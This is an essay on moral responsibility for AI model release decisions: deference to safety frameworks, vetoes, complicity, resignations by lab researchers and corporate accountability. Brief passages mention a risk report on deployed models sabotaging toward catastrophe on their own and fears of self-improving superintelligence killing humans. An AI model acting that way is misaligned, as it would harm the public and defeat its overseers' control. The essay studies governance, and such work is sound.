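None of this applies unless the authority deserves to be followed. Raz's main test, the normal justification thesis, compares two ways of acting. You can try to work out for yourself what you have most reason to do, or you can accept the authority's directions as binding. The authority passes if the second method would probably bring you closer to doing what you already had reason to do. There is a further condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it yourself. (Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a committee had better judgment.)

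Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well and knows less than the board about managing a marina has good reason to obey without reconsidering the arguments. The board has already considered them, and its decision settles the matter much as a court's final ruling does.

The test can have different results for different people in the same company. A payments engineer who knows no biology would almost certainly do better by accepting the reviewers' conclusion about a biological threshold. A virologist on the testing team might not, though she might do better by deferring to the reviewers about hacking.

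Raz also thinks that people must be able to know that an authority passes his test. Placani doubts that the test can give them this knowledge. In her view, it gives them a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. A more practical difficulty is that AI frameworks have hardly any track record against the disasters they exist to prevent. If each release a framework allowed carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, ten releases in a row would still avoid one about 82% of the time. An employee therefore can't learn much from a clean record. She would learn more from seeing whether reviewers find faults and whether the company fixes them before launch.

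Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test supplies the wrong kind of reason for authority. You might manage your money better by obeying a shrewd neighbour, but that gives her no right to command you. The objection is weaker inside a company, where employees have agreed to follow the rules. But their agreement is with the company, and outsiders who might be harmed have made no such agreement.

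### If ten people each had a veto

Someone could accept much of this and still want the framework to be only a minimum. Under this proposal, nobody could release a model that failed the framework's tests, but any participant who thought a release unsafe could stop it. This removes the worry about the overconfident head of products, since people could depart from the rules only to be more cautious.

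The more people who can each block a release, the more likely it is that one of them will block a safe model by honest mistake. Suppose a model is safe, ten people can each block it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so they would block the release about 40% of the time. In general, if N people each have an error rate of p, the chance that they will block a safe release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With twenty people and the same 5% error rate, it is 64%. To get it down to 5% with ten people, each could be wrong only about once in 200 cases, and probably no one judges AI risk that accurately.

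Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the same formula for the opposite situation, in which any member of a group can act alone. They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The more people who could do this, the more likely one of them is to badly overestimate the benefits. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, can arise even when no one is selfish or systematically biased. Vetoes create the reverse problem because the most pessimistic person decides, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council blocks a resolution that the others support.

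Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position first share their evidence. If they still disagree, each can ask what it would imply if no one else shared their view. In one version of their model, where any one of four people can launch an initiative, the group does best if each person acts only when they estimate its value to be above break-even by about the size of a typical error. By the same logic, a lone objector to a release would need to see a clear danger rather than a slight one.

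People can also "comply in action, defy in thought" by leaving the decision to a group or to one person while continuing to disagree. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, because the decision would no longer be exposed to several people's errors. The rule would not protect anyone from that person's bad judgment. OpenAI's rule that the chief executive decides has the same advantage and the same weakness, though a chief executive presumably knows more about AI than someone chosen by height.

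The calculation so far has assumed a safe model. Suppose instead that the model is dangerous and each of the ten has a 70% chance of noticing. A single decision-maker would let it through 30% of the time, while ten independent people with vetoes would let it through about six times in a million. That large benefit might be worth a lot of delay, since a company can launch a blocked model next month but can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

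However, a company could require two objections to stop a release, instead of giving everyone a veto or leaving the decision to one person. The same ten people would then block a safe model about 9% of the time and miss a dangerous one about once in 7,000 cases. The numbers are a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but not against asking everyone what they think or pausing when several people object.

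Real reviewers are not independent. If all ten have read the same summary, they will share its mistakes. If their errors always coincided, the group would block only 5% of safe releases, but it would miss 30% of dangerous ones, the same as one person. Most cases fall in between. If a shared fault led all ten to object to 4% of safe releases, and separate mistakes raised each person's rate to 5%, the group would block about 14% of safe releases.

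Independence also fails in a way that helps the lone objector, because when people divide the work, she may have evidence that nobody else has seen. Nine approvals then count for little against her, since the approvers never looked at what worries her. It would be a mistake to count votes before she has shown the others her evidence.

The unilateralist's curse applies to companies as well as to their staff. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to national law, the country most optimistic about an initiative is most likely to allow it, so the problem recurs between countries. Similarly, if several developers could release a dangerous capability and every employee defers to her own company, the most optimistic company will probably release it first. An executive who tells an engineer not to act on her private judgment should therefore be prepared for a regulator or other developers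 to tell the company not to act on its own.

History gives some reason to doubt the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from people who defied the consensus, an admission that the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably opposed it. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have counted the views of the wider public, many of whom might have wanted the leak. That second reply is hard to reconcile with leaving AI releases to insiders, since the public would bear most of the harm from a bad one.

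### Bad rules, interested authors and silence

An employee who faithfully follows an inadequate framework might help cause a disaster. Defenders of reliance can answer that Raz's test is comparative, and that a flawed framework may still be better than one engineer's guess. They can add that an engineer who disagrees with a threshold can argue for a different one before the next release. This answer is fair when informed people disagree about the rule, but much weaker when the rule is plainly terrible. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* criticises Estlund and Massimo Renzo, who holds a related view, for not adequately distinguishing seriously wrong orders that bind soldiers from those that don't.

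For a release, a workable distinction might be between errors that someone could find only by redoing the whole assessment and errors she could notice while doing her own job. The evaluator whose software cuts off answers can tell that the score is wrong without a theory of acceptable risk.

The company's interest in launching is a more serious problem. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the existing institutions people defer to can be biased. On Raz's account, an authority should act mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs, and a framework designed to make launches easy would not meet that standard. The defender can reply that employees have interests too, since they may own shares or have spent two years on the model, and that a rule written last year is harder to bend than a judgment made in launch week.

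That reply works for thresholds but less well for the decision to accept residual risk, which leaders make when the launch is already close. The Frontier Model Forum warns that when developers judge new models by their marginal risk, the accepted level of risk may rise a little with each release, which it calls "risk creep". Each step would look small to people who wanted to take it. Adding more reviewers from the same company might not help, because bias from a shared interest doesn't average out as random errors do. It would help more to have reviewers with no stake in the launch see the evidence before the decision, but at Anthropic they will usually comment afterwards.

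A framework may also not cover the harm in question. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks suit risks that are severe, credible, fast or irreversible, and greater than those from existing tools. A chatbot that worsened some users' depression would probably not meet any framework's description of catastrophic risk. The defender's best reply is that companies have other policies. The Forum reports that many developers manage a broad range of risks outside their frameworks, so another team may be dealing with the problem, and an engineer who finds that team can rely on it too. But if nobody is dealing with it, the argument for reliance no longer applies. By Raz's own reasoning, a rule excludes only considerations within its jurisdiction, so "I followed the framework" does not answer a question about a harm the framework never addressed.

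### When reliance is reasonable

A person can reasonably rely on a framework if some identifiable person or group is really weighing whether to release the model, has the evidence to do it, and is free to say no. The framework, or another policy that people actually apply, must cover the harm in question. Whoever wrote the framework should have settled the main rules before this launch was at stake, and someone who doesn't profit from the launch should be checking how the company applies them. The person relying on the framework must also have done her own task honestly, which includes reporting her doubts to someone who can act on them.

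She can find out most of this without redoing the risk assessment, by asking who decides, whether they will see her caveats, and what happened the last time a reviewer objected. How much she should ask depends on her position and how bad the harm could be. A payments engineer can take much more on trust than the chair of a review group can. The final decision-maker can rely on colleagues for the test results but not for the decision itself, because they have all left that to him.

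Relying on reviewers can also stop being reasonable partway through a release decision. In the hypothetical case of OpenAI's model Kestrel, the engineer can sensibly let the Safety Advisory Group decide whether six hours is fast enough to catch a suspicious account. Then he hears that the head of products has dropped the one-month limit the group recommended. The release may still be defensible, but he can no longer assume that the reviewers thought it was safe.

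## The view that each person must still judge the release

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, argued in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) that only children really obey. In her view, an adult who follows orders supports the organisation or law behind them, because leaders can't carry out anything large unless other people join in. She therefore wanted to ask such people why they had supported it instead of why they had obeyed.

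Even Raz's argument for deferring to an authority requires somebody to check whether the authority deserves deference, and an employee who follows a safety framework can't leave that check to the framework. On the view that each person must still judge the release, she has to repeat the check at every launch, because the model, the reviewers and the rules may all have changed since the last one. She can learn from the framework what her colleagues tested and how much risk they consider tolerable, but she must still decide for herself whether to take part.

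Arendt also had an answer for defendants who called themselves cogs in a machine that would have run just as well without them. A court could ask why they had become cogs or remained so. She noticed that the people who refused to take part tended to be doubters who were used to making up their own minds and who asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards, rather than people with the firmest moral codes. Many respectable Germans had swapped one set of rules for another almost overnight. This may be her most useful observation for AI developers. Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026, and an employee whose only standard was "what the framework requires" would have had to change her mind each time the requirements changed.

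Arendt was writing about people who had helped a state commit mass murder, and who didn't need a risk assessment to know it was wrong. A model release may do a great deal of good, and if it is wrong, it is usually because the risk was too high, which honest people can dispute. But an AI engineer has less of an excuse for going along with a release he is sure is wrong. Arendt accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse, and people could be killed for defying a dictatorship, whereas most engineers at these companies could find other well-paid work.

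The same caution applies to the rule from the Nuremberg trials that acting on someone's instruction does not transfer responsibility for the act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the rule among fifty older practices that might guide the control of AI, but presents them only as analogies. The version that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 1950 also applies only if the person had a moral choice.

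### Joining in and helping

Arendt's claim leaves open how much responsibility each supporter has. Philosophers treat this as a question of complicity, which means sharing in a wrong that other people commit or that a group commits together.

Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, starts from the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have killed about as many people if any one crew had stayed at home. Kutz argues that each airman is accountable because he intended to do his part in something they were all doing together, whether or not his own bombs changed the result. If we were responsible only for the difference we make, no airman would be responsible for any of the deaths, which Kutz finds unacceptable.

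On this account, whether an employee has joined a launch depends largely on what she takes herself to be doing. An evaluator might say that her project is to find out what the model can do, and that selling it is someone else's. But if she knows that her report is a step in the launch and writes it to complete that step, she has joined the launch.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that people can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoers' aims. One of their main cases is the refugee camps that formed in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Lepora is a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, which provided aid in the camps. Many of the killers lived in the camps, controlled them and took a share of the aid. The aid workers hated what the killers had done, but knew that their aid was helping them regroup.

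For Lepora and Goodin, complicity comes in degrees. It depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely the person acted, what she knew, and how central her contribution was. Knowledge here means knowing both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. Very roughly, they multiply these factors and add something if she also shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody could put real numbers into this formula, but multiplying matters because a person with a central role may deserve no blame if she had no way of knowing what was going on. Someone who knew everything may deserve a lot of blame even for a modest role.

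They also think complicity can be the right choice. A doctor may be right to stay in the camp because her patients would die without her, as long as she counts the help she gives the killers as a real reason to leave. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps in late 1994, and other sections stayed longer.

### Four people in one release

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Its framework requires extra review if the model can break into half of a set of test systems. The evaluator reports that the model broke into 40% of them, and that the rate was still rising when her time ran out. The safeguards engineer builds a filter that stops 98 out of 100 malicious requests, which is better than the framework requires. The product manager drops the identity check for new accounts because it is putting customers off,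 and the framework has no rule about identity checks. The chief executive reads about all this and approves the launch. A criminal gang then opens hundreds of accounts and uses the model to shut down several hospitals.

The gang attacked the hospitals, and none of the four people at the company wanted that. They might share in a different wrong, launching with too much risk. If the launch was reasonable given what they could have known, there was no such wrong for them to be complicit in, however terrible the result.

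It probably wasn't reasonable. If each malicious request has an independent 2% chance of passing the filter, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98^100). An identity check would have let the company ban him after the first few attempts. Without one, he can open a new account and keep trying.

The chief executive's approval was essential, he knew about both the filter and the accounts, and nobody forced him to approve. He is more than an accomplice, since the decision was his.

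The product manager's commercial change looked small, but it removed the protection that made a 98% filter good enough. Her contribution was therefore much more central than her job title suggests. How much blame she deserves depends on what she knew. If she had never seen the 98% figure, she should at least have asked the engineer whether his filter relied on the identity check.

The engineer's filter made an attack harder, but the framework required a filter, so the company couldn't have launched without one. When a framework makes safety work a condition of release, the release depends on the people who do that work. That is enough to make him a participant on Kutz's account. But without his filter, the company would probably have used a worse one that just met the requirement, so it would be strange to blame him for building his. If he heard about the identity check and kept quiet, that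 would be a much better reason to blame him.

The evaluator's score also helped the model get approved. However, she reported it honestly and told the decision-makers about the rising trend, the fact most likely to make them hesitate, so she deserves little or no blame. She would deserve considerably more blame if she had left out the trend because nobody had asked for it.

All four complied with the framework. Anyone who looked only at compliance would have to treat them alike.

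### "My part makes no difference"

The engineer might reply that the launch would have gone ahead whatever he did. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that this kind of excuse can fail even when it is true. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases the current to every victim by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause terrible pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

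Suppose a company stops a release if two of its ten reviewers object. All ten see the same serious flaw, but none of them objects. Each can truthfully say that her objection alone would not have stopped the release. But together they allowed a dangerous model to be released, and it would be absurd if none of them were to blame.

Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances. Suppose the designers of a nuclear reactor disregard any fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. With enough parts and reactors, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. AI models operate at this kind of scale. A dangerous failure that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about a hundred times in a hundred million.

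One reply is that release decisions are not much like the torture case, because the torturers all do the same thing and none of them is in charge. Parfit himself limited the group that causes a harm to the smallest group whose members could have prevented it if they had all acted differently. At a company where the chief executive can stop any launch, that group might be the chief executive alone. A defender of personal judgment can answer with Kutz, who ties responsibility to joining a project rather than to being able to prevent its results. But someone who rejects Kutz can accept everything Parfit says about small contributions and still deny that the engineer shares responsibility for the harm.

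Another reply is that the torturers' acts do no good, whereas an evaluator's work can. If every evaluator at an AI company refused to work, the company might release its models without proper tests. So the answer to "what if everyone did that?" can count in favour of taking part.

### "Someone worse would do it"

People who accept that their work matters sometimes defend doing it by saying that someone else would take their place if they refused. Bernard Williams (1973) gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the post will go to someone with no scruples who will push the research much harder.

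If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do after we refuse. If George must abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that the efficient choice, it is hard to see how they were ever his commitments.

The obvious objection is that George's refusal might protect his conscience at the expense of the people the weapons would kill, who would presumably prefer a reluctant chemist to a keen one. I don't think Williams's appeal to integrity removes this objection, and he did not claim that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion example, where a man can save nineteen captives by shooting one, Williams thought that shooting was probably right.

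In many real cases, a better answer to the colleague is to doubt his prediction, since he wants George to take the job and the keen replacement might be less talented or might not exist. His argument also works equally well on every reluctant applicant, so a laboratory could fill all its posts with people who oppose its work. Arendt made the related point that, in her experience, people who chose the lesser evil quickly forgot that they had chosen an evil.

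George's presence helps only if he does the job slowly or badly, whereas an evaluator at an AI company reduces the danger by doing her job well. Someone who trains more capable models is much closer to George. The more diligently he works, the sooner what he fears will arrive, unless his employer would use its lead more safely than its competitors would use theirs.

Companies make the same argument about themselves when they say that less careful developers would lead if they stopped. An opinion column, Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, asks why a runaway increase in machine intelligence would make everyone safer just because it began at Anthropic. An employee who relies on the argument should be able to answer that question. The column is less convincing when it turns to a software executive who doubts that such an increase will happen at all.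 If he is right, the race is less dangerous and it matters less who wins.

### A professional code and a former employee's principles

The idea that rules need personal judgment is fairly conventional in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists, revised its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in 2018. The code requires members to follow the rules that apply to their work, including their employer's policies, unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. Members who judge a rule unethical should challenge it and consider using the existing channels before they break it. Anyone who breaks a rule must accept responsibility for doing so.

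A safety framework is an employer's policy, so the code gives it real weight but doesn't treat it as final. Another clause requires that if people can't reliably predict a machine learning system's future risks, they reassess those risks frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. Whether or not the code changes behaviour, an engineer who cites it to oppose a launch is appealing to an ordinary professional standard.

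William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams (which tried to make AI systems act as people intend), drew up more specific principles after he resigned. He had begun thinking about them when OpenAI was discussing its first *Preparedness Framework*. By his account, the early draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew posed a "Critical" risk, and a senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted such a commitment, but he remained uncomfortable that the chief executive would have the final say.

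Saunders wanted principles that would still work for someone who was biased, misinformed, or being deliberately misled. The first is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority for a decision that circumstances allow. Another is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Four are about races: have an exit strategy, keep accurate information about competitors, weigh how bad it would be if they won against the dangers of racing, and seriously try the alternatives. He also advises people not to give power to anyone who can't be held to account, and to notice when they can no longer follow their own principles.

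Most of these are decisions for executives, but an engineer can turn them into questions about her employer, such as when anyone last checked how far ahead the competitor is.

"Overwhelming evidence" is the hardest part to apply. Saunders first suggested that benefits slightly larger than the harms would not be enough, but that benefits ten times as large might be. After a reader objected that requiring a tenfold margin would cripple even responsible developers, he replaced the ratio with something like 95% confidence that the action does more good than harm, allowing for one's own bias. This is still far stricter than the standard for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which must include an argument that the benefits exceed the risks.

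### One who left and one who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

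His other reasons appear in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report that translates his posts at length. He called accepting the race an arrogant gamble and thought a private company had no right to start its final stage. He thought people who want to hurry should need extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. He was hopeful about alternatives because the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American developers easier to imagine. However, he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

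Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to eventually lead people to cut corners. He is a clear example of someone who thought a company could follow its own procedures and still be doing something he should not help with. Although he still held shares in OpenAI, he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but little evidence that he was right.

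Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. In posts quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He worried about superintelligence that comes from AI systems improving themselves.

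Hubinger did not explain in these posts why he stays. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* interprets him as accepting the argument that stopping would let someone less worried take the lead. The reasons he did give, that present models are low risk and that the company is trying its best, would let an employee approve or help launch a release today in good conscience. They give much less support to the larger project, which by his own estimate may kill everyone.

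This difference between a release and the project it belongs to explains much of the disagreement. Coxon objected to the project. Reviewers using a framework that covers one model at a time could correctly approve every model without addressing his objection, because each launch also funds the next model and adds to the pressure on competitors.

The two men also did different work. Coxon helped make models more capable, which makes his case similar to George's. Hubinger's job is to find out how such models go wrong and prevent it. So they could agree completely about the danger and both make the right choice. But Hubinger's work, like the engineer's filter, also helps Anthropic go ahead, and his staying may reassure people who assume that a safety researcher would leave if things were bad enough. By publishing his estimate, he at least made that assumption harder to hold.

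Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race. He wanted other researchers to act too. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* quotes him asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". His appeal to them is a sensible use of Parfit's argument, since several resignations together could achieve what one cannot. But if only the most worried people resign, the company may be left with less cautious staff and much the same plans.

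### What conscience asks of people who stay

The duty to judge a release usually requires something smaller than resignation, though resignation gets the most attention. None of these smaller acts lets one person block a launch, so the argument against giving ten people a veto each doesn't apply to them.

The easiest step is to ask questions. An engineer can ask what has changed since he did his tests, in addition to the questions that anyone relying on a framework should ask. He should ask while there is still time to act on the answers. Someone who avoids asking because he suspects he won't like the answer can't later use his ignorance as an excuse.

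If the answers are bad, he can put his objection in writing. A useful objection describes the danger, the evidence for it and what would change the writer's mind, so that a reader can act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record objections before a decision, along with the name of anyone who overrides them, and keep junior objectors' names out of the public summary. They point out that a company that logs an objection after the decision can show that it heard the objection, but not that the objection could have changed anything.

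Reviewers can also put their judgment on record when they broadly agree with a decision. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic also published an internal review by Hubinger and a colleague, which let outsiders compare the company's conclusion with its own reviewers' assessment of the reasoning.

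Declining a task is more serious. It makes most sense when the task would require someone to state what she believes is false or remove a protection she thinks is necessary. An engineer who built a filter might refuse to certify it as adequate but keep maintaining it, because users are safer if it works. He should refuse openly rather than agree and then work slowly or slant a test. The company may well find somebody else to sign, but it will know that the engineer who built the filter refused.

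An employee can also raise the matter above her manager, with the advisory group, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board. The Association for Computing Machinery's code obliges members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and accepts that they may have to go outside the organisation if its leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reports can themselves cause harm. How far she should go depends on how serious the danger is, how strong her evidence is and what protection the law and her employer give her. Others may share her concern. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

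All of this is easier for people who can afford to lose the job. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his finances so that he stayed comfortable with leaving and with the company's shares losing value. He admitted that some risk to his judgment remained. A reader asked why he was taking shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to deploy. The question applies even more strongly to people who approve releases.

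The engineer whose filter relied on an identity check could probably have met this duty with a short message to the product manager and the chief executive. He could have told them that his 98% figure assumed the company could ban attackers, that this was no longer true, and that he thought the launch should wait until someone had retested the filter. If they had ignored him, he would have had to decide what to do next.

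## The view that the company and its leaders should answer

The engineer who sends that message has done about as much as his job allows. He can't postpone the launch, bring back the identity check or give the evaluators another month, but the company and the few people who run it can. On the third view, they should answer for a release because they wrote the framework, decided who would apply it and could have stopped the launch.

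People who hold this view disagree about who should answer for a release decision. Some think the company is a responsible agent, distinct from anyone who works there. Others think one named senior person must answer for each decision, because a company can apologise, pay a fine and carry on as before.

### How a company can decide what its members reject

When people say that a company decided something, they often mean only that its managers did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that we have reason to treat some groups as agents, because a group's decision can differ from what most of its members think.

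Suppose a company's rules allow a release only if the model's capability is below a set threshold and its safeguards work. (Real frameworks tend to require strong safeguards only above the threshold, but the stricter rule keeps the example simple.) Three reviewers consider a model.

| | Is capability below the threshold? | Do the safeguards work? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
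| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The reviewers find by two votes to one that the capability is low enough, and by two to one that the safeguards work. Under the company's rule, those findings permit the release, but two of the three reviewers oppose it. None of the three has reasoned badly. B and C each reject a different finding, and the other two reviewers outvote them on it.

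The company could count the votes on the release itself and hold the model back. Its records would then show that it found the capability low and the safeguards adequate but refused a release that met both conditions, which it would struggle to explain. Or it could use what List and Pettit call the premise-based procedure, basing the decision on its two findings, and release a model that most of its reviewers wanted to hold back.

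They had proved in 2002 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments for every combination of individual views if it treats all members equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. A group that wants to reason consistently will therefore sometimes have to adopt a position that most of its members reject. That position still depends entirely on what the members think and how they are organised, but nobody could discover it by asking each of them about the release.

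List and Pettit argue that we can hold an agent responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and controls what it does. A developer with evaluators, a written framework and a board seems to meet all three conditions.

Suppose that the released model was too capable and that its safeguards didn't work. A was wrong about both questions, B about the first and C about the second. But B and C were right to oppose the release. We can criticise B and C for one mistaken vote each, but that doesn't seem to account for the launch. List and Pettit can hold the company responsible for launching, while its members remain responsible for how they voted and for the rules that combined their votes.

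Those rules affect safety. Suppose each reviewer independently answers each question correctly 80% of the time. A majority of three then gets a question right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, of the time. If the model meets both conditions, the reviewers release it about 80% of the time when they vote on the premises and about 70% of the time when they vote directly on the release. If the capability is too high but the safeguards work, they wrongly release the model about 9% of the time when they vote on the premises and about 7% of the time when they vote directly. Whoever chose the procedure accepted one of these pairs of risks, perhaps years before the model existed.

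OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle releases by majority vote. One or two officers decide, and anyone can ask them what they believed, so the example is less relevant to the final approval. However, List and Pettit also discuss organisations that give each premise to a different group of specialists, which is closer to how developers work.

Suppose the evaluators find that a model's capability is low but doubt the filter, while the safeguards engineers trust the filter but suspect that the model can do more than the tests showed. Everyone who understands either subject well therefore thinks the company should wait. But each team reports only on its own subject, and the chief executive approves the release because both reports are favourable.

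### Why blame the company, and why that isn't enough

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the later prosecution for manslaughter failed because the judge found too little evidence against any one senior person. Pettit argues that if we look only for guilty individuals, people will have an incentive to organise so that nobody is guilty of very much.

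Some failures also seem to be the fault of an organisation more than of anyone in it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Japanese nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the industry's governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", so serious safety problems persisted while the formal procedures were followed. A safety framework could have the same effect if it required people to complete forms but gave them no reason to mention problems the forms left out.

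Holding the company responsible also has practical advantages. The company still exists after the staff who approved a release have left, it has money to compensate victims, and it can change how it makes decisions. When OpenAI divided its preparedness work among different people in 2026, the company remained responsible for how it had handled earlier models. Kierans and colleagues think AI developers should also remain responsible for harm that customers do with their models. They compare this to the liability of nuclear operators, who must answer for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security.

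The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations aren't morally responsible for anything they do, because people carry out every corporate act. Blaming the company also hurts people who had no part in the decision. A large fine comes out of the shareholders' money and may lead to junior staff losing their jobs. Pettit can reply that holding a company responsible doesn't excuse its members. That reply is good in theory, but in practice a settlement with the company often ends the matter, much as Thompson feared that a leader's public show of "taking responsibility" would.

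Financial liability is also a weak deterrent for the disasters that safety frameworks cover. A developer whose model helped start a pandemic would owe many times what it owned and could not pay the rest. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped what operators would pay for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap did not limit the harm an accident could do. An executive deciding whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe might reasonably conclude that the company would lose the same amount whether a thousand people died or a million. Holding her personally responsible for the decision is one way to give her another reason to be careful.

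### A named owner, a recorded challenge and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues made a detailed proposal of this kind in October 2026. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while doing so can still make a difference. These people must also face consequences if they fail to use that ability. Someone who can only warn or publish a report does not have control under this definition.

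Under the first part of the proposal, each consequential decision would have a named owner. The owner would have to be a senior person with real authority, not a committee or a job title, and the record of their responsibility would have to remain even if the company replaced them. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, so the rule would also cover earlier decisions that made the release hard to avoid, such as which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor.

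The second part is the objection, which must be recorded before the decision and come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch going ahead. The record would also cover who supplied the evidence, whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision, and what happened later. An outside supervisor would read the full record.

The third part is the power to stop. A company must show that somebody has used this power or tested it in front of an independent observer, or admit that nobody has. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer the statement "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. They don't treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops might reflect either a vigilant supervisor or poor earlier work. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

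The record for Kestrel, the hypothetical OpenAI model that the head of products released to everybody against advice, would name her as the owner. It would also include the two reviewers' objection to the six-hour delay and the recommendation to begin with vetted laboratories. Before the launch, she would have had to write down why she rejected that recommendation. Her reason, that a competitor sells something similar, might have seemed less convincing to her once she had written it down and signed it.

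This proposal avoids a common problem with personal accountability, that people judge a decision by how it turned out. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose that reviewers instead check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, admitted what was uncertain, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. If a careful decision turned out badly, the person who made it could use the record in their defense.

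Their analogy to a rocket launch needs more caution. Before a launch, controllers ask each station whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. If every AI reviewer had that power, honest mistakes would block many safe releases. The detailed proposal gives it only to an independent supervisor, and only for a short published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a model above a stated level of capability. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive.

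A developer could start on its own by publishing its decision records and naming who holds each power. A contract could then give an outsider the power to stop the company, and a law could eventually make the arrangement binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract would be weakest when it mattered most, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from it.

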